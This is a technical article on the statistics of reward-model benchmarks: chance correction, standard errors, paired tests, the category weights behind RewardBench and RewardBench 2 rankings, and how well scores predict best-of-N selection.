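An accuracy of 90% on pairs gives k = 0.80, where k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 75% gives 0.67 on items with four answers but 0.50 on items with two. A negative k means the model tends to prefer the wrong answer, as Starling-RM-34B did on the LLMBar Neighbor pairs (31.3% accuracy, or k = −0.37). The formula doesn't apply to the Ties score in RewardBench 2, because that score is not a plain accuracy.

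Correcting for chance aligns pairwise and best-of-four scores at chance and at 100%, but not in between, because beating three rejected answers is harder than beating one. If a reward model got 90% of pairs right and the three comparisons in a best-of-four item were independent, it would win all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Under the same assumption, a best-of-four score of 75% corresponds to 91% on pairs, so the gap between 90% on pairs and 75% in best-of-four shrinks to about one point.

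The three comparisons in best-of-four are not independent, because they all involve the same chosen answer. If that answer gets an unusually low reward, it will probably lose to several of the others at once. With random rewards, for example, best-of-four accuracy is 25%, whereas independence would imply 12.5%. A better approximation is to treat all rewards as normally distributed with the same variance, with a higher mean for chosen answers. Then 90% on pairs corresponds to about 78% in best-of-four, and 75% in best-of-four corresponds to about 88% on pairs. Results from RMGAP, the test of matching style to requests, support this approximation. No model there exceeded 70.0% on pairs, which would limit best-of-four accuracy to 34% under independence and about 47% under the normal approximation. The best model reached 49.3% in best-of-four.

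A simple rule can also be a more useful baseline than guessing. Frick and colleagues scored 59.8% on PPE's human votes by always favouring the longer answer. Athene-RM-70B scored 66.6%, which is a third of the way from chance to 100%, but only a sixth of the way from 59.8% to 100%.

### How much a score depends on the choice of items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures by how much. If a reward model earns 1 point with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its score on one item is

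p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For 74.3% on the 475 Factuality items, this is √(0.743 × 0.257 / 475) = 0.020, or two percentage points. About 95% of such draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Smaller categories are much less precise:

| Category | Items | Example | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
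|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 495 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 98.4% | 0.6 | 97.3–99.5% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 475 | Tulu 3 8B SFT with the Tulu mix, 74.3% | 2.0 | 70.4–78.2% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 183 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% | 3.1 | 71.6–83.6% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Claude Opus 4, 41.9% | 3.9 | 34.3–49.5% |
| RM-Bench chat | 129 | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, 61.3% | at most 4.3 | 52.9–69.7% |
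| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, 46.8% | 7.3 | 32.5–61.1% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's score on GPTOut is below chance, but with 47 items it could easily belong to a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

The figure for RM-Bench is an upper limit because each prompt contributes nine comparisons. Counting all 1,161 comparisons as independent would give 1.4 points, which is too small because the nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six answers. Treating each prompt as one cluster accounts for this overlap. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. PPE also needs clustering, because several of its correctness pairs share each prompt and some people cast several of its votes.

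*evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, notes that most evaluation papers report a score with no error bar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

A language model judge that samples its verdicts adds another source of error, because it may judge the same item differently the next time. Averaging several verdicts per item reduces this error. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third. An ordinary reward model normally gives an answer the same reward every time, so running it again doesn't reduce the error.

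### Testing the 11.4-point difference

With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the Tulu mix scored 74.3% on Factuality and the Skywork mix 62.9%, with standard errors of 2.0 and 2.2 points. For two independent scores the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.2²) = 3.0 points. The 11.4-point gap is 3.8 times that. If the two models were equally accurate on questions of this kind, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 5,000 samples of questions. The 95% interval runs from about 5.5 to 17.3 points, so it is much more certain that the Tulu mix has an advantage than how large the advantage is. The 1.9-point difference after three epochs is well within one standard error.

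A paired test is better because both models scored the same 475 items. Items that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which model is more accurate, and a paired test removes them. The scores imply 353 and 299 correct items, a difference of 54. Suppose that only the Tulu-mix model was right on 81 items and only the Skywork-mix model on 27. With b and c for these two counts,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(108 − 54² / 475) / 475 = 0.021

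The difference is now 5.4 standard errors instead of 3.8. The counts 81 and 27 are invented, since they can't be worked out from category totals. They match a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the value in Miller's worked example.

Pairing matters most for small gaps. At the same correlation, a gap between 76% and 72% on 475 items is 1.4 standard errors without pairing and 2.0 with it. For language models that generate answers, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers can make differences several times smaller detectable. Pairing requires results for each item, which Lambert and colleagues released for RewardBench.

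Neither test accounts for the randomness of training, because both compare two finished models, and training again on the same data would produce slightly different ones. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with identical settings, and within each pair the RewardBench 2 averages differ by about one point. Scores in single categories probably vary more. The Factuality difference appeared on all five smaller base models, which is better evidence that the data caused it.

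Comparing models on many categories also produces false alarms. If two equally good models are compared on six independent tests, the chance that at least one difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

### Limits set by the labels

Where people disagree, even a perfect reward model can't score 100%. In 2024, the highest accuracy Frick and colleagues measured on PPE's votes was 68.6%, from several language models judging together. The two best models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* later reached 77.3% and 79.8%, so 68.6% was not the ceiling for these votes, even though it was close to Lambert and colleagues' upper limit for older preference sets.

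The real ceiling on accuracy depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If a share q of labellers prefers the more popular answer in a pair, a perfect predictor picks that answer and matches a random labeller with probability q, while two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair, q, and therefore the ceiling, would be about 84%. If they had instead been unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still have agreed 73% of the time, but the ceiling would be 73%.

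PPE has one vote per comparison, so we don't know how often voters would agree. Depending on that rate, Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% could be half of the possible improvement over chance or nearly three quarters of it. In the newest scores, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is 6.7 points ahead of the Qwen3 version of the same size, which had the same training pairs. Some of that lead may come from fitting benchmark labels, given the Llama version's results in Land and Bikel's audit, even though the Skywork team removed training examples that overlapped with benchmark prompts.

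Scores in factual categories have ceilings too. If 5% of the labels in a category are wrong, a reward model that is always right scores 95%. Careful human labelling doesn't remove the problem. When annotators relabelled the Skywork team's verified pairs without help from language models, they matched the existing labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

### Comparing with other models first

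Ceilings and difficulty are hard to measure directly, so the practical check is to compare how other reward models score on the same category. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the median is 94.2% on Focus and 76.2% on Factuality, so a gap of 18 points is normal.

| Model | Focus | Rank | Factuality | Rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 21 | 94.2% | | 76.2% | | 18.0 |
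| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 2 | 68.8% | 19 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 86.2% | 19 | 82.7% | 4 | 3.5 |

A model with 90% on Focus and 75% on Factuality would be close to the median on Factuality, but 17 of the 21 models would score higher on Focus. Relative to the other models, it would be weaker on Focus, even though that is its higher score. Claude Opus 4 shows the same pattern. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, by contrast, does have a factual weakness. The gap between its Focus and Factuality scores is 10.8 points wider than the gap between the medians, and this difference is nearly five times the standard error of the model's own gap.

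One model's gap can be compared with another's. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Tulu-mix model scored 3.0 points higher on Factuality than on Focus, while the Skywork-mix model scored 30.8 points lower on Factuality than on Focus. The 3.0-point gap means little by itself because it is only about one standard error. But the two gaps differ by 33.8 points, almost nine standard errors. Both models faced the same items, so a difference in difficulty between the categories can't easily explain this.

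This method finds only relative weaknesses. The median score on Precise Instruction Following is 45.0%, so a model at the median still fails more than half of the items. Competing models may also share a weakness. The Skywork team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

### Correlation and the range of models

If two tests ranked reward models the same way, a gap between them would seldom matter. Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between five tests across 17 reward models. Recalculating from the published scores without the three controls trained on reversed preferences gives a different picture:

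| Tests compared | All 17 models | Without the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench and PPE correctness | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RM-Bench and RewardBench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| PPE correctness and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| PPE votes and PPE correctness | 0.93 | 0.63 |
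| PPE votes and RM-Bench | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| PPE votes and RewardBench 2 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| PPE votes and RewardBench | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The four lowest values all involve the human votes. The tests with constructed or checked answers still agree fairly well with one another.

Correlations fall when the range of models narrows, even if the relationship between the tests stays the same. Suppose a model's score on one test is a fixed multiple of its score x on another, plus a constant and noise. Then

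r² = slope² × variance of x / (slope² × variance of x + variance of noise)

The few very weak control models spread the RewardBench 2 scores so widely that noise has little effect on the correlation. The scores have a standard deviation of 18.1 points with the controls and 6.6 without them. If the slope and noise stayed the same, the narrower spread alone would lower a correlation of 0.89 to about 0.58. The observed correlation without the controls is 0.46, which is compatible with 0.58 because the 95% interval with 14 models runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. Dropping the next-weakest model as well lowers the correlation to 0.14.

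A narrow range of scores can't be the whole explanation, however. The Skywork team's results include 24 older Bradley-Terry reward models from many developers. Their RewardBench 2 scores run from 39.0% to 76.7%, a wider spread than among the 14, yet the correlation with accuracy on PPE's votes is only 0.04. Much of this is due to QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which ties for the highest RewardBench 2 score but has the lowest accuracy on the votes. Without it, the correlation is 0.31.

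Among the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models the correlation is 0.93, although their RewardBench 2 scores vary slightly less than those of the 24. These eight have nearly the same training data and differ mainly in size and base model. The two groups' correlations probably differ because a more capable base model raises most scores together, while different training data can raise one score and lower another. Pooling all 32 models gives a correlation of 0.48, which describes neither group. A high correlation within one family of models is therefore a poor reason to skip one of the tests when choosing between good reward models trained on different data.

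## How category weights decide a ranking

Of the two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT on a single collection of preference data, the Skywork-mix model has the higher RewardBench 2 average, 66.7% to 63.5%. Without the Focus category, the Tulu-mix model leads, 61.9% to 61.3%. Only the category weights differ between the two averages, and the benchmark's creators chose the original weights for general use.

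### RewardBench and its older preference sets

RewardBench has the sections Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues added a fifth, Prior Sets, which consists of test data from four older preference collections. The overall score is

score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

In the paper, Lambert and colleagues say they gave the older sets half weight because the sets are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. On their leaderboard page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the maintainers give another reason: developers could raise their scores by training on the public training data from the same collections.

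Items within a section can also carry different weights. Every item in Chat counts equally, but in Reasoning, 447 mathematics items share half the weight and 984 code items share the other half. One Chat item therefore affects the overall score about 5.5 times as much as one code item.

Many later papers leave out Prior Sets and average the other four sections. For two models in the 2024 table, this changes which one is ahead:

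| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Score with Prior Sets | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 58.1% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| StableLM-2-12B-chat | 96.6% | 55.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 48.4% | 77.4% | 81.0% |

StableLM's scores on the first four sections total 5.0 points more than RM-Mistral's, but it trails by 26.9 points on Prior Sets. If the first four sections each have a weight of 1, RM-Mistral leads whenever Prior Sets has a weight above 5.0 / 26.9, or about 0.19. StableLM was trained with DPO, and Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generalise poorly to Prior Sets. The weight given to that section largely determines how DPO models compare with ordinary reward models.

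The 2024 table mixes the two rules. Two Prometheus judges have no Prior Sets score, and their overall scores match a plain average of the other four sections. One of them, Prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, ranks 12th of the 20 models with 75.3%, just above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO with 74.8%. If all 20 models are averaged over those four sections, Nous-Hermes leads Prometheus by 77.2% to 75.3%, and Prometheus falls to 18th, while the top five models keep their places.

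The same reward model can therefore have two correct overall scores. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 89.0% in the 2024 table but 90.8% in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which uses four sections. *Reason Only When Needed* also reports four sections and an overall score. Comparing an older score with a newer one requires checking whether both include Prior Sets. Without Prior Sets, the two chat sections make up half of the overall score instead of 44%. Neither version has a section for factual accuracy.

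### RewardBench 2 and the Ties score

RewardBench 2 uses an unweighted average of six categories, although they range from 102 items in Ties to 495 in Focus, so one Ties item counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item. Counting all 1,865 items equally would widen the Skywork-mix model's lead from about 3 points to about 5, because Focus is the largest category and the model's best.

Equal category weights also make the average less precise. Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Math together contain 24% of the items but account for about 80% of the sampling variance in the Tulu-mix model's average. This estimate treats the Ties score as a simple share of items. The standard error of that average is about 1.3 points.

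The Ties score, for questions with several right answers, has two parts. Write m for the lowest reward given to a right answer, M for the highest reward given to a right answer, and w for the highest reward given to a wrong one. The two conditions are

accuracy: m > w

margin: m − w > M − m

Suppose a reward model scores the colours of the rainbow between 4.2 and 5.0 and gives "brown" 3.9. It meets the first condition because every right answer scores higher than the wrong one. It fails the second because the gap between the lowest right answer and the wrong one (0.3) is smaller than the spread among right answers (0.8). If "brown" got 3.0, the gap would be 1.2 and the model would meet both conditions.

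Malik and colleagues justify the second condition with an argument about reinforcement learning. If a reward model strongly prefers "red" to "green", training pushes the policy towards always answering "red", and this push should be weaker than the push towards correct answers. The overall Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts, but neither the paper nor the leaderboard page gives the weights.

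A judge that only picks the best answer gives no score margins, so some later papers change how they handle Ties. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties by which answer the judge selects, and warns that its average is not comparable with published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and averages the other five categories. It also sets aside 100 items from each category to develop its method, which leaves only 60 in Precise Instruction Following. That category still makes up a fifth of the average, and at 45% accuracy its standard error is 6.4 points.

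### Finding the weight that reverses an order

The difference between two averages is the sum of the category differences, each multiplied by its weight. For the two models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the differences are as follows:

| Category | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Skywork mix minus Tulu mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3% | 62.9% | −11.4 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 35.6% | 37.5% | +1.9 |
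| Math | 62.3% | 60.7% | −1.6 |
| Safety | 81.1% | 88.0% | +6.9 |
| Focus | 71.3% | 93.7% | +22.4 |
| Ties | 56.1% | 57.5% | +1.4 |
| Sum | | | +19.6 |

Dividing 19.6 by six gives the Skywork-mix model's lead of 3.3 points before rounding. Without the Focus category, the sum is −2.8, and dividing by five puts the model 0.6 points behind. The standard error of that difference is about two points if we treat the two models' results as independent, so the models are effectively level on those five categories.

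To find how much Factuality would have to count, give it weight v and leave the other five categories at 1. The other differences add up to 31.0, so the models tie when

31.0 − 11.4 × v = 0

v = 31.0 / 11.4 = 2.7

The Tulu-mix model leads the Skywork-mix model if Factuality counts more than about 2.7 times as much as each other category. At that threshold, Factuality has 35% of the total weight (2.7 / 7.7) instead of 17%. The Tulu-mix model also leads if Focus gets less than an eighth of the weight of each other category (2.8 / 22.4 = 0.125).

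The threshold is lower on some other base models:

| Base model | Skywork mix's lead in the average | Factuality weight that reverses it | Factuality's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 4.0 points | 3.6 | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 3.2 points | 2.7 | 35% |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 2.7 points | 2.4 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.8 points | 1.6 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.1 points | 1.5 | 23% |

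These thresholds are rough, since each comes from a single pair of training runs and every difference has a sampling error. But a developer can use them without choosing exact weights, by judging only whether factual accuracy matters enough to pass the threshold. Someone building an assistant that answers questions about medicines may well care more than 1.5 times as much about factual errors as about each of the other categories. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that developer should prefer the Tulu mix despite its lower average. A developer whose users mostly want help with drafting has little reason to prefer it.

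Lambert, who worked on both benchmarks, recommends this kind of choice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, saying that users can judge models on the dimensions that matter most to them instead of relying on one score. Item-level responses from 188 models to Malik and colleagues' benchmark are public, so developers can also reweight individual items, for example by keeping only questions close to the intended use.

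### How firm the current order is

The original RewardBench leaderboard is frozen. Its page on Hugging Face warns that many of the top models were trained on AI-generated data that unintentionally overlapped with the benchmark. For RewardBench 2, the creators' most recent published ranking is in the paper, which Malik and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. These are its first six models, with two averages recalculated over five categories:

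| Model | Published average | Without Ties | Without Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 82.1% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (judge) | 80.5% | 78.5% | 77.3% |
| PGRM | 80.0% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 79.5% | 74.8% |

First place does not depend on either category. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b has a higher Factuality score than the leader, but to overtake it, Factuality would need 5.7 times the weight of each other category, or more than half of the total. The order below first place is less stable. Dropping Ties, which has 5% of the items, moves Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth to third and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 from 11th to 16th. Dropping Focus moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from fifth to second.

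Recalculating a ranking without one component is a quick test of how much the ranking depends on it. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of language models on financial tasks, reports this test for nine measures and 13 models. It compares rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The lowest τ was 0.974, meaning only one of the 78 pairs changed order. Among the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2, dropping the Ties category reverses about one pair in eight, for a τ of roughly 0.75.

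A model can also reach the top of a six-category average by improving in just one category. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b's six scores add up to 12.3 points less than the leader's. It could take first place by getting 20 more of the 160 Precise Instruction Following items right. Improving only in Focus wouldn't be enough, because it already scores 96.8% there.

### Nominal and effective weight

Each category in RewardBench 2 has a nominal weight of one sixth, but a category on which all the models score the same can't change their order at any weight. A category's effective weight depends on how much its scores vary between the models being compared, and on whether they vary in the same direction as the average. One way to measure it is

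effective share = nominal weight × covariance(category score, average) / variance(average)

The covariance is large when models with high category scores also have high averages. The shares add up to 100%. For the 21 leading models, they come out as follows:

| Category | Nominal share | Standard deviation of the scores, in points | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | 17% | 8.2 | 32% |
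| Math | 17% | 7.0 | 24% |
| Factuality | 17% | 5.5 | 20% |
| Ties | 17% | 7.2 | 20% |
| Focus | 17% | 4.9 | 2% |
| Safety | 17% | 2.6 | 2% |

Focus and Safety make up a third of the nominal weight but account for only about 4% of the differences in the average. Safety contributes little because its scores are close together. Focus scores vary almost as much as Factuality scores but correlate only weakly with the average, partly because the two Gemini judges have high averages but the lowest Focus scores on the list. A high rank among these models is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model judges relevance to the request.

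A category's effective weight can differ considerably from one set of models to another. Between the two models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT, Focus contributes 22.4 points to a total difference of 19.6, so it alone determines which one ranks higher.

The older benchmark has a similar mismatch. Among its ten best open models in 2024, Chat scores differ by at most 2.8 points, while Prior Sets scores differ by up to 26.9. Prior Sets counts half as much as Chat, but it can still change the overall score by 3.0 points, compared with 0.6 for Chat.

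### Rules other than the mean

A plain mean treats one point in any category as worth one point in any other. Other rules make different assumptions, and they don't all favour the same model trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT:

| Rule | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six categories | 63.5% | 66.7% | Skywork mix |
| Mean with Factuality counted three times | 66.2% | 65.8% | Tulu mix |
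| Median category | 66.8% | 61.8% | Tulu mix |
| Number of categories won | 2 | 4 | Skywork mix |
| Lowest category | 35.6% | 37.5% | Skywork mix |
| Mean of standardised scores | −2.5 | −1.6 | Skywork mix |
| Lowest standardised score | −4.4 | −3.1 | Skywork mix |
| Dominance | | | neither |

Standardising a category means subtracting a reference group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The figures in the table use the 21 leading models as the reference group. Standardising stops a category from counting more merely because its scores are spread out. The plain mean is sensitive to such differences in scale. *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports an experiment with synthetic scores in which doubling one task's scores badly distorted the mean ranking but did not change rankings based only on the order within each task.

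But standardising gives more weight to small differences in categories where the top models have nearly equal scores. After standardising, one point on Safety counts about three times as much as one point on Precise Instruction Following. In a nearly solved category, a few mislabelled items could cause much of the remaining variation, and standardising would magnify it. The result also depends on the reference group, so adding a few weak models to a leaderboard can change the order of two strong ones.

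Ranking models by their lowest category score guards against a serious weakness, but it is misleading unless the scores are standardised. All 21 leading models score lowest on Precise Instruction Following, so a ranking by raw lowest score would rank them on that category alone. The 1.9-point difference in the table comes from three items out of 160.

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. No choice of positive weights can then reverse their order. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B dominates nine of the other 20 leading models, and each of the remaining 11 would rank ahead of it under some set of weights. Dominance is the safest basis for a comparison, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the two models in the table.

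Counting the categories a model wins gives each category one vote. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rules of this kind and lets users choose among them according to their preferences. It cites the objection that the system with the highest mean may beat the others only on a few unusual tasks. Counting wins has the opposite fault, because a win by three items counts as much as a win by a hundred. With Focus removed, the Skywork-mix model has a lower mean but still wins three of the five remaining categories, two of them by less than two points.

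Rules for combining task scores into a ranking also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the number of tasks a developer would have to train on directly to put a given model first. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median number of tasks needed was 13 when models were ranked by arithmetic mean, 12 when they were ranked by median or by majority voting, and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate, the average share of competitors that a model beats on each task. RewardBench 2 has only six categories, so it offers less protection under any of these rules.

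Duplicate categories cause a different problem, because a benchmark with two very similar tests gives double weight to whatever they share. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this with weights that depend on how similar the tests are, so that adding a near-copy doesn't change the result much. It also points out that benchmarks, unlike elections, have no built-in reason to treat every task equally.

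An average over several benchmarks can double-count in the same way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) averages six columns, two of which come from PPE (its human votes and its correctness set). Starling-RM-34B leads Eurus-RM-7B by 61.9% to 61.8% on this average, despite scoring 45.5% on RewardBench 2 against 58.1% for Eurus. Merging the two PPE columns into one puts Eurus ahead by 62.2% to 62.0%. Neither lead is large enough to matter, but the two models would swap places in a table sorted by the average.

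### Evidence for looking at the weakest category

Researchers can test which of these rules best predicts how useful a reward model is, though none is right in the abstract. Frick and colleagues did this by training one policy with each of nine reward models and collecting votes on the policies' answers from Chatbot Arena visitors.

Each reward model had scores on six kinds of request in PPE's human preference set: hard, easy, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and a group called "similar". The scores in each category were standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the reward models. Each model was then summarised by a quantile of its six standardised scores, where 0 is the lowest, 0.5 the median and 1 the highest.

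Frick and colleagues found that lower quantiles predicted the votes better for nearly every measure they tried. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training, so strength in other domains doesn't make up for it.

The result is some reason to worry about a reward model that scores very low in one category, even if its average is high, but it is weak evidence for any exact rule. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the team picked the best quantile after seeing the results. The experiment also did not test whether a low Factuality score harms a policy more than a high Focus score helps it, because its six categories were kinds of request, all labelled by human votes.

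## How well the scores predict best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a reward model only has to give a good answer the highest score. Testing how well benchmark scores predict selection results takes fairly little computation, because a research group can generate the candidate answers once and have every reward model score the same set. Malik and colleagues ran this test on 113 reward models. Factuality scores predicted the results better than scores on Focus, the category closest to chat, but the design of the test favoured Factuality.

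### 113 reward models choosing from the same answers

Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model chose one, and the team scored the chosen answers. The prompts came from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for short programming tasks, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, PopQA for short factual questions, IFEval for instructions that a program can check, and AlpacaEval 2 for open-ended requests, where a language model judges the answers.

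Across the 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tasks. If both quantities are normally distributed, the reward model with the higher benchmark score is also the better selector in a share of pairs equal to

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is about 84% for r = 0.87.

Factuality scores had the highest correlation with best-of-N results of the six categories. Math scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, and results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than results on the other tasks.

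PopQA tests knowledge of facts more directly than the other six tasks, so its result is surprising if Factuality predicts selection because it measures that knowledge. Malik and colleagues point out that PopQA results also correlate less with the other tasks. Factuality may predict the average partly because it rises with the base model's general ability. Larger reward models scored higher on Factuality in the team's comparisons, and they are probably better at picking correct mathematics solutions too. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raising one reward model's Factuality score would improve its selections.

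### Two models that break the pattern

Malik and colleagues publish the selection results of 17 of the reward models, along with their scores on five benchmarks. Three of the 17 are the controls trained on reversed preferences, and two were trained only on the Skywork mix. The correlations with the best-of-16 result depend heavily on which of these models are included:

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the controls | Also without the two Skywork-mix models |
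|---|---|---|---|
| PPE votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| PPE correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Every benchmark appears to predict best-of-N selection very well when the controls are included. Among the 14 serious models, the one with the higher RewardBench 2 average was the better selector in 69 of 90 pairs (77%), excluding one pair with equal averages. In 12 of the other 21 pairs, a Skywork-mix model selected worse than a model with a lower average. Without the two Skywork-mix models, all five benchmarks predict selection about equally well.

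RewardBench and RewardBench 2 each have a category made up largely of answers to the wrong request (Chat Hard and Focus, respectively). Training with the Skywork mix greatly improves scores in these categories. Skywork-mix models rank lower on the other three tests, which have no such category.

Human votes are the strongest predictor among the 14, even though most of the seven tasks have checkable answers. This is weak evidence that votes are the best guide in general, because the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.66 to 0.96 for the votes and about 0.2 to 0.9 for RewardBench 2) and most of the 14 are closely related.

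### Same base model, same settings, different data

One pair of reward models isolates the effect of the data more closely. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, one on the Tulu mix and the other on the Skywork mix. These are their scores, with the mislabelled columns in the paper's appendix corrected:

| | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Skywork minus Tulu |
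|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 70.3% | 62.9% | −7.4 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 37.5% | 41.9% | +4.4 |
| Math | 62.3% | 61.2% | −1.1 |
| Safety | 78.7% | 91.1% | +12.4 |
| Focus | 59.8% | 82.6% | +22.8 |
| Ties | 51.7% | 53.7% | +2.0 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 60.0% | 65.6% | +5.6 |
| Best-of-16 result on the seven tasks | 53.6 | 49.2 | −4.4 |

The Skywork-mix model has the higher average but is the worse selector. Its lead comes entirely from Focus and Safety, and none of the seven tasks tests safety. It averages half a point lower on the other four categories.

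The 4.4-point difference is unlikely to be due to training randomness. Within the two pairs of reward models that have identical settings, selection results differ by only 0.6 and 0.7 points. The second Skywork-mix model, which trained for two epochs, reached 50.0. Five of the six Tulu-mix models on the same base did better, and the exception had trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate. One of the controls with reversed preferences averaged only 42.0% on RewardBench 2 but reached 49.8 in selection, slightly more than the Skywork-mix model in the table.

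A third model with the same base and settings was trained on both mixes. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu mix raised the RewardBench 2 average by about eight points, to 67.9%, but raised the selection result on the seven tasks by only 0.2 points, to 53.8.

One such pair is enough to disprove the rule that a higher average means better selection. But it can't show that the Factuality difference caused the worse result, because the two collections differ in many other ways. The Tulu mix is larger, so one epoch meant more training steps. It also includes answers written by Tulu's SFT model, which generated the candidates in this experiment. The Tulu-mix model was therefore trained on answers from the same model whose candidates it scored, an advantage it might lose with candidates from another language model.

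### Why Focus had little chance to matter

Malik and colleagues attribute the weak results for Focus and Ties to the choice of tasks, none of which directly tests the skills in those categories. AlpacaEval 2 is the only task made up of open-ended requests, and it counts for a seventh of the average. A reward model could be much better at choosing helpful advice or a well-written letter without scoring much higher on the other six tasks.

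Adding more chat tasks might not change this, because the rejected answers in Focus respond to altered requests. In best-of-N selection, all 16 candidates respond to the user's actual request, so a policy that usually stays on topic produces few of the off-topic answers that Focus tests for. Telling apart relevant answers of different quality matters more, and PPE's votes come closer to testing that. If this explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of chat tests that compare relevant answers.

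### Why the answers came from a weak model

The choice of generator also limits the result. Malik and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the fully trained Tulu 3 8B, but rejected them because too many of the models' 16 answers were correct.

If K of the 16 answers to a question are right, a random choice is right with probability K/16, and a perfect reward model is right every time as long as K is at least 1. The most a reward model can add is therefore

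1 − K/16

When eight of 16 candidate answers are right, perfect selection would beat random selection by 50 percentage points. When 15 are right, the gap is only about six points, so even large differences between reward models barely affect the result.

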